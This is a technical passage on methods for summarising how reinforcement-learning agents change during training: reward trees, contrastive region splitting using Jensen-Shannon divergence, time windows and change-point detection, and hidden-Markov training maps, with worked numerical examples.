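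Two recordings of the same checkpoint can produce different trees. For example, a checkpoint might go north or east from the starting corner with equal probability. If more of its ten recorded episodes go north, the first split is at y = 2.5, and if more go east, it is at x = 2.5. Trees fitted to two separate recordings of this checkpoint would have different first splits at least 28% of the time. Every later split depends on the first, so a small change in the data can rearrange the whole tree. A later section describes how to test whether a particular tree is stable.

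A simple remedy is to fit one tree to the pooled data from all the checkpoints, with the same number of rows from each, and keep it fixed. When we pool the ten episodes from A and the ten from B, the splits at y = 2.5 and x = 2.5 are equally good. If we break ties in favour of y, the pooled tree has the same five leaves as the tree for A. We can then count how often each checkpoint visits each leaf and record which way it goes from there.

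| Leaf | Share of A's moves | Share of B's moves | A goes north | B goes north |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top row | 40% | 10% | 0% | 0% |
| Middle row | 25% | 25% | 100% | 100% |
| Starting corner | 25% | 25% | 80% | 20% |
| Middle of south wall | 5% | 20% | 0% | 0% |
| South-east corner | 5% | 20% | 100% | 100% |

The table correctly places the change of policy in the starting corner, and the other rows show its effect on where the agent goes. But the middle row looks the same for both checkpoints, although A is usually west of the pillar and B east of it. The tree does not separate these two cells because both checkpoints go north from each of them. Choosing splits for contrast, as the next section describes, would favour separating them.

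### Reward trees

A tree can also come from people's judgements of what the agent should do. In *Interpretable Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Tree-Structured Reward Functions* (2021), Bewley and Lecue show people pairs of recorded episodes and ask which is better. From the answers they estimate a score μ_i for each episode i. They then grow a tree over states and actions and give each leaf x a reward per step:

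r_x = Σ_i N_xi (μ_i/T) / Σ_i N_xi

Here N_xi is the number of steps that episode i spends in leaf x, and T is the episode length. Suppose one 200-step episode has a score of 20 and spends 30 steps in a leaf, while another has a score of −10 and spends 10 steps there. The leaf's reward is (30 × 0.1 − 10 × 0.05)/40 = 0.0625. The agent then trains on these rewards instead of a hand-written reward function.

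Because the tree's leaves are fixed, the number of steps in each leaf can be compared across all training episodes. Bewley and Lecue plot these counts as a heatmap, with a row for each leaf and a column for each episode. Multiplying each row by its leaf's reward gives that leaf's contribution to the learning curve, and adding up the contributions in each column gives the ordinary learning curve.

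The heatmap was used to find out why a simulated car often failed to drive to its goal. The car's reward tree came from a survey of 62 people, and training lasted 1,000 episodes. By episode 50 the car had learned to avoid two leaves with negative reward. It then settled mostly in two leaves with moderate positive reward. Visits to the leaf for reaching the goal rose slowly during the first half of training, peaked around episode 700 and then fell.

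The tree's structure revealed the cause of the problem. The car always started facing right, so in most of the successful episodes in the survey the goal was somewhere ahead and the car drove straight towards it. The tree had learned to reward driving straight regardless of where the goal was, and to penalise the car for leaving a narrow corridor. Episode 950, in which the car reached the goal, was in the top 10% by the learned reward, but so was episode 975, in which the car drove straight ahead with the goal behind it.

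Bewley and Lecue's other example is an agent in a maze that contains food and lava. A program supplied the preferences, using a known reward function. The tree changed during the first 100 episodes, so they drew a graph of which leaves had split or merged at each update. They then fixed the tree at nine leaves and trained for 300 more episodes. At first the agent spent about equal time in the food leaf and one other leaf, but by around episode 250 it spent most of its time in the food leaf. When it occasionally failed, it had got stuck in a third leaf.

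Updating the tree during training makes trees difficult to compare again. In *Reward Learning with Trees*, Bewley, Lawry and colleagues (2022) found that growing each new tree from the previous one preserved poor early splits, so they regrew the tree from scratch after every episode. The rules still tended to stabilise, because later updates added little to a growing set of preferences. Anyone who has kept the episodes can avoid the problem by passing them all through the final tree and recounting the visits.

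*Reward Learning with Trees* also measured how much performance is lost in exchange for this readability. On three simulated aircraft tasks, with preferences again supplied by a program, agents trained with trees of about 20 leaves flew somewhat worse than agents trained with neural-network reward functions. The shortfall is relative to an agent trained on the true reward, where 0 means equal performance and 1 means no better than random. The median shortfall on the three tasks was 0.12, 0.04 and 0.05 for the trees, and 0.00, −0.03 and 0.01 for the networks. *Learning Interpretable Models of Aircraft Handling Behaviour by Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) continued this work and used only tests on one feature at a time, because rules that combine several features are much harder to read. *Can Differentiable Decision Trees Enable Interpretable Reward Learning from Human Feedback?*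 (2023) instead trains the whole tree by gradient descent, like a neural network, so that the tree can work directly from images.

A reward tree is useful for checking whether an agent is getting closer to what people asked for, but it can miss changes in behaviour that don't affect the reward. In the room example, a person who cares only about reaching the goal quickly would have no preference between the two routes. The resulting tree might therefore put both walls in the same leaf, which would make A and B look identical.

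## Fitting one set of regions to all checkpoints

The pooled policy tree could not show that A and B usually pass on different sides of the pillar. At a 2022 workshop on explainable AI, Bewley and colleagues presented a method that divides the state space once, using data from all the checkpoints. It places boundaries where they help most to tell which checkpoint was acting, then calculates each checkpoint's transition probabilities over the same regions.

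### From counts to probabilities

Suppose there are k checkpoints and m regions. Let N_i(x,x′) be the number of times checkpoint i went from region x to region x′ in one step, including steps that stayed in the same region. Each checkpoint then has a table of m × m counts, and there are two useful ways to turn it into probabilities:

J_i(x,x′) = N_i(x,x′) / (total of the whole table)

P_i(x′|x) = N_i(x,x′) / (total of row x)

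The joint distribution J_i gives the probability that a transition drawn at random from checkpoint i's data goes from x to x′. The conditional distribution P_i gives the probability that the agent goes to x′ when it is in x, and it defines the checkpoint's Markov chain over regions. J_i also depends on visitation, the share of time the agent spends in each region, because J_i(x,x′) is the visitation of x multiplied by P_i(x′|x).

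The modeller also chooses a weight ρ_i for each checkpoint, and the weights add up to 1. Bewley and colleagues describe each weight as the level of interest in that checkpoint. In the simplest case, every weight is 1/k.

For example, an early and a late checkpoint might have 100 transitions each and equal weights. A boundary divides the space into a left and a right region.

| Transition | Early count | Late count | Probability that it came from the early checkpoint |
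|---|---|---|---|
| Left to left | 40 | 10 | 0.80 |
| Left to right | 10 | 10 | 0.50 |
| Right to left | 10 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Right to right | 40 | 80 | 0.33 |

### Guessing the checkpoint

The last column comes from Bayes' rule. Suppose someone picks a checkpoint at random according to the weights, picks one of its transitions at random, and reveals only the two regions. The probability that the transition came from checkpoint i is

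Pr(i|x,x′) = ρ_i J_i(x,x′) / Σ_j ρ_j J_j(x,x′)

For a transition from left to left, this is 0.5 × 0.4/(0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 0.8 for the early checkpoint.

A good division into regions gives the true checkpoint a high probability on average. Bewley and colleagues measure this by the logarithm of that probability, averaged over checkpoints and transitions:

E = Σ_i ρ_i Σ_{x,x′} J_i(x,x′) log Pr(i|x,x′)

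Write M for the weighted average of the joint distributions, M = Σ_j ρ_j J_j. The logarithm of the fraction then breaks into three parts: log ρ_i + log J_i(x,x′) − log M(x,x′). Averaging each part gives an entropy, H(p) = −Σ p log p, which is larger the more evenly a distribution is spread out. The result is

E = H(M) − Σ_i ρ_i H(J_i) − H(ρ)

The Jensen-Shannon divergence (JSD) is the part that depends on the regions:

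JSD = H(M) − Σ_i ρ_i H(J_i)

So E = JSD − H(ρ). Because H(ρ) is the same however the space is divided, the division with the highest JSD also makes the checkpoint easiest to guess.

JSD is 0 when all the checkpoints have the same joint distribution. Its maximum is H(ρ), which it reaches when no two checkpoints share any kind of transition. It also equals the mutual information between the checkpoint and the transition, which is how much learning one reduces uncertainty about the other, on average.

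In the example, with natural logarithms, the early table has an entropy of 1.1935, the late table 0.6390 and their average 1.0331. This gives

JSD = 1.0331 − (1.1935 + 0.6390)/2 ≈ 0.117

The highest possible value for two equally weighted checkpoints is ln 2 ≈ 0.693. Before a transition is seen, each checkpoint has a probability of 0.5. Seeing the transition raises the geometric mean of the true checkpoint's probability to about 0.56, so a single transition is weak evidence of which checkpoint produced it, even though the two tables look quite different.

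### Choosing the boundaries

Splitting a region can never lower the JSD, since someone who knows the smaller regions also knows the larger one. Maximising JSD alone would therefore make every state its own region. Bewley and colleagues subtract a fixed cost α for each region after the first, and maximise

JSD − α(m − 1)

Their algorithm starts with a single region covering the whole space, for which the JSD is zero. At each step, it tries splitting every existing region on every variable at every permitted threshold, and keeps the split that raises the JSD most. It stops when no split would raise the JSD by more than α.

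Suppose α = 0.05. The split into left and right gains 0.117, so it is worth making. A split on a second variable, into low and high, might give transition counts, in the same order as before, of 45, 5, 5 and 45 for the early checkpoint and 40, 5, 5 and 50 for the late one. The JSD is about 0.001, so the algorithm would reject this split. It would try the second variable again inside the left and right regions, because a variable with little contrast across the whole space may have more within one part of it.

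Once the boundary is in place, we can compare the checkpoints by their conditional probabilities of crossing it. The early checkpoint crosses from left to right on 10 of the 50 steps that start on the left, and the late one on 10 of 20, so the probability rises from 0.2 to 0.5. The probability of crossing back falls from 0.2 to 0. Both checkpoints cross from left to right 10 times, so comparing raw counts would miss the increase.

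Computation depends mainly on the number of thresholds and the size of the tables. In the maze, Bewley and colleagues spaced the thresholds 0.1 apart on two axes running from 0 to 10, which gives 198 possible first splits. For the lunar lander, they used percentiles of the data on eight variables, which gives at most 792 first splits. Later steps have more candidate splits because a threshold can cross several regions.

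Their program moves through the thresholds in order and updates the counts as it goes, because recounting every transition for each candidate would be slow. At each step, it only has to reassign transitions that start or end between one threshold and the next. They do not give a general bound on the running time, but the size of the tables gives a rough idea. After a split of one of m regions, 4m entries in each checkpoint's table involve the new regions, and only these affect the gain. With 11 regions, that means 33,000 numbers per candidate for 750 policies, or 880 for 20 saved checkpoints.

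### Where the agent goes and what it does there

The JSD combines two kinds of change. An agent may spend its time in different places, or it may do something different when it gets to the same place. Bewley and colleagues do not separate the two in their objective, but the chain rule for mutual information makes it possible to do so afterwards. Writing I for mutual information and I(x′; i | x) for what the next region reveals about the checkpoint once the present region is known,

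I(x,x′; i) = I(x; i) + I(x′; i | x)

The left-hand side is the JSD. The first term on the right is the contribution of visitation, and the second is the contribution of conduct, meaning what the agent does next from each region.

In the example, the early checkpoint starts 50% of its transitions on the left and the late one 20%. The JSD between these two visitation distributions is 0.051, which leaves 0.117 − 0.051 = 0.066 for conduct. The left contributes 0.015 of the conduct term and the right 0.051, so the end of crossing back contributes more than three times as much as the increase in crossing over, although the probability of crossing back changed by less. This is partly because the checkpoints spend more of their time on the right, and partly because a crossing from right to left identifies the early checkpoint with certainty.

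The values of the two terms depend on their order. Taking the end region of each transition first would give 0.102 for the end region and 0.015 for the start region given the end. Taking the start region first makes more sense because the policy acts from there.

Researchers who study why predictive models fail on new data use the same formula. *An Information-theoretic Approach to Distribution Shifts* (Federici, Tomioka and Forré, 2021) divides the difference between training and test data into covariate shift, a change in the inputs, and concept shift, a change in how outputs depend on inputs. Visitation corresponds to covariate shift and conduct to concept shift. That version covers only two groups of data, but *How Does Distribution Matching Help Domain Generalization* (2024) extends it to any number, which is necessary for comparing many checkpoints.

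The same work proves that if a model uses one table of conditional probabilities for all checkpoints, its average error is at least as large as the conduct term, whichever table is chosen. The error is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, the average log-probability lost by using the wrong distribution. In the example, treating the agent's conduct as constant would give an average error of at least 0.066 per transition.

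The division matters because the algorithm can split a region even when the agent still behaves the same way there. Suppose an early lander spends 80% of its time left of the landing pad and a late one spends 20%. At both checkpoints, the lander crosses the centre line on one step in ten, whichever side it is on. Splitting at the centre line gives a JSD of 0.193, above the penalty of 0.05, but all of it comes from visitation. A boundary therefore doesn't always mark a change in the policy near it, and the cause could be a decision much earlier in the flight.

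It is also possible to miss a real change in behaviour. *Ask Your Advisor* (2026) trains a small controller to decide when a language-model agent should consult a stronger model. The paper tracks how often the controller consults and how often its preferred action in a given state changes, and warns that the policy can still be changing when the overall consultation rate is steady. For example, a controller could consult less in one kind of situation and more in another without changing the overall rate.

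### The room divided for contrast

We apply the algorithm to checkpoints A and B, using ten episodes of each and leaving out failed attempts as before. All four possible first splits gain 0.071. If we choose the one at x = 1.5, which separates the west column from the rest, the best second split divides the rest at y = 2.5 and raises the JSD to 0.193. This gives three regions: the west column, the other two cells of the top row, and a south-east region made up of the other three cells the agent can enter. No further split gains anything, because every kind of transition between or within regions now belongs to only one of the two routes.

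Unlike the five leaves of the pooled policy tree, these three regions separate the two cells of the middle row, but they merge the starting corner with the rest of the west column.

| From the west column | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Stays in the column | 62% | 29% |
| Moves to the top row | 31% | 14% |
| Moves to the south-east region | 8% | 57% |

The table shows that B leaves the column by the south more often. Only the starting corner is different, but the table makes it look as if the agent had changed its behaviour all along the west wall.

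The chain rule can't fully correct this. With the three regions, visitation accounts for 0.119 of the JSD and conduct for 0.074. With one region per cell, the total is still 0.193, but visitation accounts for 0.145 and conduct for 0.048, all of it in the starting corner. Merging cells therefore makes some of the difference in where A and B go look like a difference in what they do. Federici and colleagues describe the same effect in predictive models, where discarding part of the input can increase the measured concept shift.

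It seems better to keep using the JSD to choose the regions, and report both terms for the result, than to choose splits for the conduct term alone. The conduct term can fall as the regions get smaller. In the room, it is 0.025 with two regions, 0.074 with three and 0.048 with a region for each cell. A search that maximised it could therefore choose large regions because changes in visitation can look like changes in conduct there. If most of a region's apparent change is in conduct, one can split the region further by hand and see whether the change remains.

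### What a greedy search can miss

Like CART, the algorithm is greedy, so it can miss splits that are useful only in combination. If α were 0.08, it would not split the room at all, because the best first split gains only 0.071. But dividing the room into three regions would give a net gain of 0.193 − 2 × 0.08 = 0.033, compared with zero for keeping a single region.

The algorithm can even miss a difference entirely. Suppose a drone patrols a square field. At an early checkpoint, it divides its time equally between the south-west and north-east quarters, and at a late one between the north-west and south-east quarters. If it starts each flight in one of these quarters, never leaves it and moves around in the same way in every quarter, no single vertical or horizontal boundary shows any difference between the checkpoints, so the algorithm would return one region. Dividing the field into quarters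 would give the highest possible JSD, 0.693.

A search that looked two splits ahead would find the answer in both cases, but it would have to try far more combinations. It takes less computation to let the algorithm continue after a split that raises JSD by less than α, up to some maximum number of regions, and then choose the number of regions with the highest JSD − α(m − 1). Every candidate split adds the same penalty, so changing α does not change the order in which the algorithm makes its splits, and one long run gives the results for every value of α. This would solve the problem in the room, where the second split raises JSD enough to make up for the first. It would be less reliable for the drone, because all the possible first splits are equally useless and chance differences in the data would decide between them.

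Bewley and colleagues compared the algorithm with random splitting. They simulated 100 random walks of 100 steps in a square, with the average direction of movement turning gradually from one walk to the next. In four datasets with different speeds and amounts of noise, the algorithm always reached a higher JSD than random splitting did. The comparison does not measure how far the algorithm's result falls short of the best possible division.

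Work on ordinary decision trees suggests that the shortfall may matter. In *Optimal or Greedy Decision Trees?*, van der Linden, Vos and colleagues (2024) found that trees from an exhaustive search were smaller and more accurate on average than greedy ones. This advantage did not shrink with more data, although some researchers had expected it to. Van der Linden and colleagues attribute much of it to the objective, since an exhaustive search can optimise accuracy directly, while a greedy method like CART optimises a substitute such as the Gini impurity. The contrastive algorithm already uses its real objective at every step, so it has less to gain in this respect. Bewley's 2024 thesis lists more scalable and optimal tree learning as future work.

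### Setting α and the weights

The JSD measures how well the regions distinguish the checkpoints, so α is the smallest improvement that justifies adding another region. It also limits the number of regions, because each accepted split must increase the JSD by more than α and the total increase cannot exceed H(ρ). The number of splits is therefore less than H(ρ)/α. With α = 0.05, two equally weighted checkpoints have an H(ρ) of 0.693 and allow at most 13 splits, while 750 equally weighted policies have an H(ρ) of 6.62 and allow at most 132. The same α is thus much stricter for two checkpoints than for hundreds. Its strictness also depends on the base of the logarithm, since 0.05 with natural logarithms is equivalent to 0.072 with base 2.

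Bewley and colleagues used α = 0.05 for both the maze and the lander, and got 12 regions each time, but their argument doesn't justify using 0.05 for other tasks. A sensible way to choose α is to plot the JSD against the number of regions and see where further splits stop adding much. The estimated JSD also tends to be too high when there are few data, so setting α too low will produce boundaries that reflect only noise.

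They also argue that the JSD should grow more slowly as regions are added, perhaps roughly with the logarithm of their number. Their simulations support the slowdown. The logarithmic estimate needs more caution because it assumes that each new split perfectly separates two checkpoints whose transitions were previously identical. With two equally weighted checkpoints and three regions, the estimate would already exceed the JSD's maximum of 0.693. The gains must run out as the easily separated transitions are used up.

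The weights can also determine whether a change gets its own region. Suppose that, of ten equally weighted checkpoints, the first nine behave like the early checkpoint in the example and the last behaves like the late one. The same left-right split then has a JSD of only 0.038, so the algorithm rejects it at α = 0.05. Saving many similar checkpoints can therefore hide a change that happens at the end. Giving the last checkpoint a weight of 0.5 and dividing the other 0.5 among the first nine would bring the JSD back to 0.117.

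This is a strong reason to choose the weights deliberately rather than let the amount of data set them. Bewley and colleagues weighted by the number of transitions, which suited their aim of summarising everything that happened in training. An engineer who wants to know how the final agent differs from earlier versions should choose weights that suit that comparison. Running the algorithm with two or three sets of weights would show which boundaries depend on the weights.

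### Boxes and other shapes

Each split puts a threshold on one variable, so every region is a box with sides parallel to the axes. Its definition reads as a short list of limits, such as "height below 0.5 and speed above 0.2". Converting a variable and its thresholds to different units changes the numbers in the list but not the regions.

A box is a poor fit when the contrast depends on a combination of variables. Whether a lander is descending too fast depends on both its speed and its height, so the boundary between safe and dangerous descents is likely to be a slope. The algorithm would have to approximate the slope with a staircase of boxes, and each step would add another penalty of α. If the modeller suspects that a combination matters, they can add it to the data as a variable, such as speed divided by height. Bewley and colleagues also suggest starting from known regions of interest,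 such as goals and penalty areas, and mention other shapes as possible extensions, although these might be harder to interpret.

Recent methods for explaining a single policy use one such shape, the Voronoi region. *Explainable RL Policies by Distilling to Locally-Specialized Linear Policies* (2025) places reference points in the state space and assigns each state to the nearest one. Within each resulting region, a linear formula imitates the agent's policy. The algorithm adds regions where the imitation performs badly and removes one of two neighbouring regions when their formulas are similar enough. A contrastive version could similarly undo early splits that later ones had made unnecessary, which the algorithm of Bewley and colleagues cannot do.

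*Critic-Driven Voronoi-Quantization for Distilling Deep RL Policies to Explainable Models* (2026) applies regions of this kind to a navigation task with two variables. It finds nine regions, some with boundaries close to places where the original policy changes suddenly. The regions are easy to understand on a map, but with more than two variables, one must choose which to plot, and a list of limits can't define the regions as it can a box. The shape of a Voronoi region also depends on how one scales the variables, because scaling affects which reference point is nearest.

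### Other methods called contrastive

Bewley's thesis includes the contrastive method and appears to be the method's only direct follow-up so far. Several later papers have similar titles but use "contrastive" in a different sense. In machine learning, contrastive learning usually means training a network to give similar representations to examples that belong together and different representations to examples that do not.

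*Contrastive Abstraction for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) applies this to states, assuming that successive states on a path usually belong to the same abstract state. It trains a network to represent successive states similarly, then clusters the representations to reduce the number of states and make learning easier. In the room, this would tend to keep neighbouring cells together whether A or B had visited them, while Bewley and colleagues' method separates cells that distinguish the two checkpoints.

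*ConTraIRL* (2026) comes somewhat closer. It learns from demonstrations, training one network to represent how the environment responds and another to represent the goal. It tested how well the two were separated by trying to predict both the type of dynamics and the goal from each representation. The separation was substantial but incomplete. The dynamics representation predicted the dynamics correctly 94.8% of the time, but it also predicted the goal correctly 43.6% of the time, when guessing would give 25%. The method contrasts different environments and goals, and its numerical representations would need further work to become readable regions.

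*Learning Compact State Abstractions for LLM Agents* (2026) treats a fixed language-model agent and its environment as black boxes and looks for a compact description of the state that is sufficient for that agent. Like Bewley and colleagues' method, it chooses an abstraction for existing agents without retraining them. However, a description that is sufficient for one agent may not keep the information that distinguishes that agent from an earlier version.

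*Learning to Identify Critical States for Reinforcement Learning from Videos* (2023), an older paper, describes the closest alternative. It trains one network to recognise which of two policies produced a recorded episode, and a second to pick out the states that make this recognition possible. In one comparison of two high-return policies, the second network gave high scores to states where one policy acted less well. Guessing which policy produced an episode is essentially the problem from which Bewley and colleagues derive the JSD, except that they use single transitions instead of whole episodes.

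Working with whole episodes can reveal differences that are visible only over many steps. The method can also use video, for which thresholds on individual pixels would make little sense. But it marks particular moments and gives no transition probabilities, so a reader can see where two policies differ but not how often each one makes a given transition. The networks that choose the moments are also hard to inspect. For an agent that acts on images, one could first use this method to find the important moments, then define readable features from them and fit contrastive regions to those features.

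## Dividing a training run into stages

A shared set of regions makes checkpoints comparable, but each checkpoint still has its own table of transition probabilities. With 12 regions, each table has 156 entries, so 750 policies produce 117,000 probabilities. That is too many to read, and most of them are poor estimates. Bewley and colleagues therefore pool neighbouring policies into time windows, with one table for each window.

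### Pooling neighbouring policies

The table for a window w is the weighted average of its members' tables:

J_w(x,x′) = Σ_{i in w} ρ_i J_i(x,x′) / ρ_w

Here ρ_w is the sum of the members' weights. Suppose one checkpoint has a weight of 0.1 and stays in the left region on 40% of its transitions, while its neighbour has a weight of 0.3 and stays there on 20%. The pooled figure is (0.1 × 0.4 + 0.3 × 0.2)/0.4 = 0.25. If the weights are proportional to the amount of data, pooling is the same as adding the raw counts.

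The modeller's initial windows should be just wide enough to give usable tables, because wider ones would blur changes before the algorithm had chosen any regions. The algorithm then finds the regions that best distinguish these windows. For the maze and the lander, Bewley and colleagues used one episode per initial window and accepted very sparse tables at this point.

Next, the program keeps the regions but discards the initial windows. It starts again with a single window covering the whole run, tries every permitted boundary in time, and keeps the one that raises the Jensen-Shannon divergence (JSD) between windows most. It then does the same within the resulting windows. With m regions and n windows, the full objective is

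JSD − α(m − 1) − β(n − 1)

Each extra window adds a penalty β, just as each extra region adds a penalty α. Every window must also be at least ε episodes wide. Splitting stops when no permitted boundary raises the JSD by more than β. Bewley and colleagues used β = 0.01 for both agents and set ε to 25 episodes for the maze and 15 for the lander. This produced 10 windows for the maze and 6 for the lander.

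The program fixes the regions before it looks for windows, so it can only find changes that affect movement between those regions. If an agent changes its route inside one region, the program will not mark that change with a boundary in time.

### What a split gains

The JSD between windows is H(M) − Σ_w ρ_w H(J_w), where M is the average table for the whole run and H is entropy. Splitting window 0 into windows 1 and 2 leaves M and all the other windows as they were. The gain is therefore

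gain = ρ_0 H(J_0) − ρ_1 H(J_1) − ρ_2 H(J_2)

Taking out the factor ρ_0 gives

gain = ρ_0 × [H(J_0) − (ρ_1/ρ_0) H(J_1) − (ρ_2/ρ_0) H(J_2)]

J_0 is the weighted average of J_1 and J_2, so the expression in brackets is the JSD between the two new windows. The gain from a split is therefore the old window's weight times the JSD between its two parts.

Suppose the two halves of a window have a JSD of 0.03. If the window has a weight of 0.5, splitting it gains 0.5 × 0.03 = 0.015, which is more than β = 0.01, so the program splits it. If the weight is 0.2, the gain is only 0.006 and the program leaves the window whole. The program can therefore fail to report a brief change that is as large as others it reports.

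The program splits a window only if the JSD between its halves exceeds β/ρ_0. With β = 0.01, the threshold is 0.02 for a window with half the total weight and 0.2 for one with a twentieth. The JSD cannot exceed ln 2 ≈ 0.693, so the program never splits a window with a weight below about 0.014.

Weighting checkpoints by their amount of data makes changes late in training harder to find. If late episodes are a quarter as long as early ones, splitting a hundred late episodes in two is justified only if the halves differ four times as much as they would need to for a hundred early episodes. Giving every checkpoint the same weight removes this bias.

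### Temporary and gradual changes

Greedy splitting has particular trouble with a change that later reverses. Suppose we have 200 equally weighted checkpoints from the room with the pillar, described by the three regions found earlier. The agent takes the north route in 80% of episodes, except at 20 checkpoints in the middle of training, when it does so in 20%. Isolating those checkpoints requires two boundaries, which together would gain 0.073, well above their combined penalty of 0.02. But the best single boundary gains only 0.008, so the program stops with one window and reports no change. If the same 20 checkpoints came at the end of the run, one boundary would gain the whole 0.073.

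Another problem is that a boundary does not show whether the agent changed suddenly or gradually. Suppose the preference for north falls steadily from 80% to 20% over the 200 checkpoints. The best boundary is in the middle and gains 0.046. Splitting either half again gains about 0.006, so the program stops with two windows, in which the agent goes north 65% and 35% of the time. The program would have put the boundary in the same place if the agent had switched suddenly from 80% to 20% halfway through.

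After pooling, 73% of the JSD between individual checkpoints remains for the steady fall, compared with 100% for the sudden switch. Reporting this share would help readers judge how well the windows fit, although noise in the individual tables lowers the share. Bewley and colleagues suggest using fuzzy, overlapping windows to follow smooth trends, but warn that these may be harder to interpret.

### Equal windows and exact change points

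A simple baseline cuts the run into windows of equal width. It needs no penalty, and chance patterns in the data cannot move the boundaries because they are fixed in advance. But the boundaries can fall in the wrong places. If the room agent switches suddenly after checkpoint 100, and the run is cut into five windows of 40 checkpoints, the switch falls in the middle of the third window. That window's table shows the agent going north half the time, although it did not do this at any checkpoint. The five windows keep 80% of the JSD, whereas one well-placed boundary keeps all of it.

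Finding such boundaries is a long-studied problem in statistics called change-point detection. The usual approach scores each stretch of data by how varied it is, adds a fixed penalty per stretch, and looks for the division with the lowest total. The temporal half of Bewley and colleagues' objective has this form. Because H(M) is the same for any set of windows, maximising the objective means minimising the sum of ρ_w H(J_w) + β over all windows. Their greedy search corresponds to a standard shortcut called binary segmentation.

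An exact search is also practical here, because windows are consecutive. The best division of the first 300 episodes is a final window plus the best division of everything before it, so a program can work forwards through the run, storing the best result for each length. A run of 750 episodes has only 281,625 possible windows to score. An exact search would find the temporary change in the room. There is no comparable shortcut for regions in several dimensions, so greedy splitting is much harder to justify for time than for space. As with regions, Bewley and colleagues compared their temporal splits only with random ones, which did worse.

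Change-point methods also offer a way to set β. The Bayesian information criterion (BIC), a common rule for choosing between models of different sizes, adds a penalty for each extra parameter equal to half the logarithm of the number of observations. A table for 12 regions has 155 free probabilities, so with 100,000 transitions the penalty per window is 155 × ln(100,000)/(2 × 100,000) ≈ 0.009, close to the 0.01 that Bewley and colleagues used. With 10,000 transitions it would be about 0.07. This is only a rough guide, because the calculation treats transitions as independent and assumes that all 156 kinds can occur, but it suggests that β = 0.01 may be too low for a much smaller dataset.

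Running a change-point method on the learning curve alone is another useful baseline. It would miss an agent's switch from checkpoint A's route to checkpoint B's, since the return stays the same. But if it found the same boundaries as those found from the transition data, the reward would be enough to locate the stages in training, and the transitions would be needed only to describe them.

### Training maps

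Another way to find stages is to fit a hidden Markov model to measurements of a network's weights, as Hu and colleagues do. Of the 14 measurements, six describe the size and spread of the weights, including their norm, or overall size. Three describe the biases, which are constants that each layer adds. The other five describe how strongly each layer can stretch its input. Hu and colleagues use these summaries because a model of the individual weights would need far too many parameters.

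The measurements have very different scales, so Hu and colleagues standardise them within each run. They subtract each measurement's mean over the run's checkpoints and divide by its standard deviation, using at most the first 1,000 checkpoints. The standardised values therefore show changes relative to how much each measurement varied in that run.

Each hidden state specifies a typical value for every measurement and how the measurements vary together. The model also has a probability of moving from each state to every other. Baum-Welch, a standard algorithm, fits all these numbers to many runs at once.

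Hu and colleagues choose the number of states by BIC, calculated on the 20% of runs held out from fitting. The penalty for extra parameters is substantial, since with 14 measurements, going from five states to six adds 130 parameters. In their main experiments, BIC selected between three and six states. K-means clustering, which ignores the order of the checkpoints, selected 16 clusters, the maximum allowed, in five of the six settings. A hidden Markov model fitted only to the L2 norm of the weights also needed more states than the full model.

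They present the result as a "training map", with a circle for each state and an arrow for each move that at least one run made. To label an arrow, they rank the measurements by how strongly each affects the probability of the new state, and list how the top three change.

In modular addition, all 40 runs began in state 1 and reached low error in state 3. The fastest of the three paths mentioned earlier went directly from state 1 to state 3, and the weight norm fell by 1.68 standard deviations. Another path went through state 2, where the norm was 0.59 standard deviations below its level in state 1. The slowest went first to state 5, where the norm was 2.08 standard deviations below that level, and then through state 2. So runs generalised soonest when the norm first fell by a moderate amount.

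Training on CIFAR-100, a set of photographs in 100 categories, gave a much simpler map. All 40 runs followed the same path through five states, though they spent slightly different amounts of time in each. Hu and colleagues describe this training as smooth, and the weight norms rose at every step. A method that can only describe separate stages will divide a smooth process into them, as with the steady change in the room.

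### Detours

Hu and colleagues use linear regression to find which states are associated with slow learning. They relate the share of checkpoints that each run spends in each state to the time the run takes to pass an accuracy threshold. A state is a detour state if some successful runs never visit it and its regression coefficient is positive, meaning that runs which spend longer there converge later. In modular addition, states 2 and 5 are detour states. The regression accounted for 98% of the variance in convergence time on modular addition, but only 9% on CIFAR-100, where there were no alternative paths.

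The 98% is less impressive than it looks. If all runs have the same length, a run that reaches its final state late must have spent more of its checkpoints in other states, so time spent in those states and time to convergence are partly the same quantity. Hu and colleagues say they are not using the regression to forecast convergence from early checkpoints.

They also changed the training itself. Adding layer normalisation, which keeps the signals inside a network on a steady scale, and using smaller batches made modular addition converge about 30 times faster and eliminated the alternative paths. When they removed two similar stabilising features from the CIFAR-100 network, its single path forked near the start. Runs that took the slower branch needed 7,260 steps on average to reach the threshold, compared with 3,530 for the faster one. These experiments connect detours with unstable training,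 but they do not establish that passing through a detour state slows a run down, because the changes affected all of training.

In *PolyPythias*, van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) made five-state training maps for 50 language-model runs, with ten random seeds at each of five sizes. All but two runs, both at the largest size, followed the same path. Those two entered one state early, never made the usual move to the next, and later returned to a state they had already left. They diverged from the usual path long before their test scores dropped.

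Van der Wal and colleagues could not turn this into a reliable early warning. They needed at least 120,000 of the 143,000 training steps to predict a run's final score from the time it spent in each state. With the complete runs, the regression explained 99% of the variance at the largest model size but only 3% at the next size down, which had no such outliers. Ten runs per size are also very few for a regression on five states. The maps did carry over between sizes, however. Models fitted to three of the four smaller sizes could identify the two abnormal runs at the largest size almost as well as a model fitted to that size.

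A training map can also compare different ways of training. *Curriculum Learning for LLM Pretraining* fits one hidden Markov model jointly to runs that saw the same text in four different orders. The runs all passed through the same sequence of states, and the order of the text mainly changed how long they spent in each one. Comparing the runs this way requires a joint fit, because separate fits could define different states.

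### Comparing windows with weight states

All these training maps come from supervised networks trained on fixed datasets, not from agents. They show that training runs can share stages in their weights, but not that an agent's behaviour goes through similar stages.

Bewley and colleagues' method needs only one run, and it gives a table of what the agent did in each window. Each window is a single stretch of time, so if an agent returns to an old habit, the later period gets a new window, and the reader has to notice that the two tables are alike. A hidden Markov model can assign both periods to the same state, and can identify that state in other runs too. However, it needs many runs, 40 in most of Hu and colleagues' experiments, and its states describe the network's weights rather than its behaviour.

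A map can leave out a major change in what a network can do, as the one for modular addition does. While the network was still in state 1, its error on the training examples fell almost to zero and its error on new examples rose. It had memorised the answers, but the map has no boundary there. Conversely, Hu and colleagues fitted a map to five runs of the language model BERT and found two different paths, although the training error fell at about the same rate in all five.

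Fitting a hidden Markov model to measurements of behaviour could combine the advantages of both methods. For an agent, these measurements might be the share of time it spends in each region and its probabilities of moving between regions, recorded at every checkpoint of many runs. Stages could then recur and still describe the agent's behaviour. Neither Bewley and colleagues nor Hu and colleagues tried this.

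### Stages in a reinforcement-learning agent

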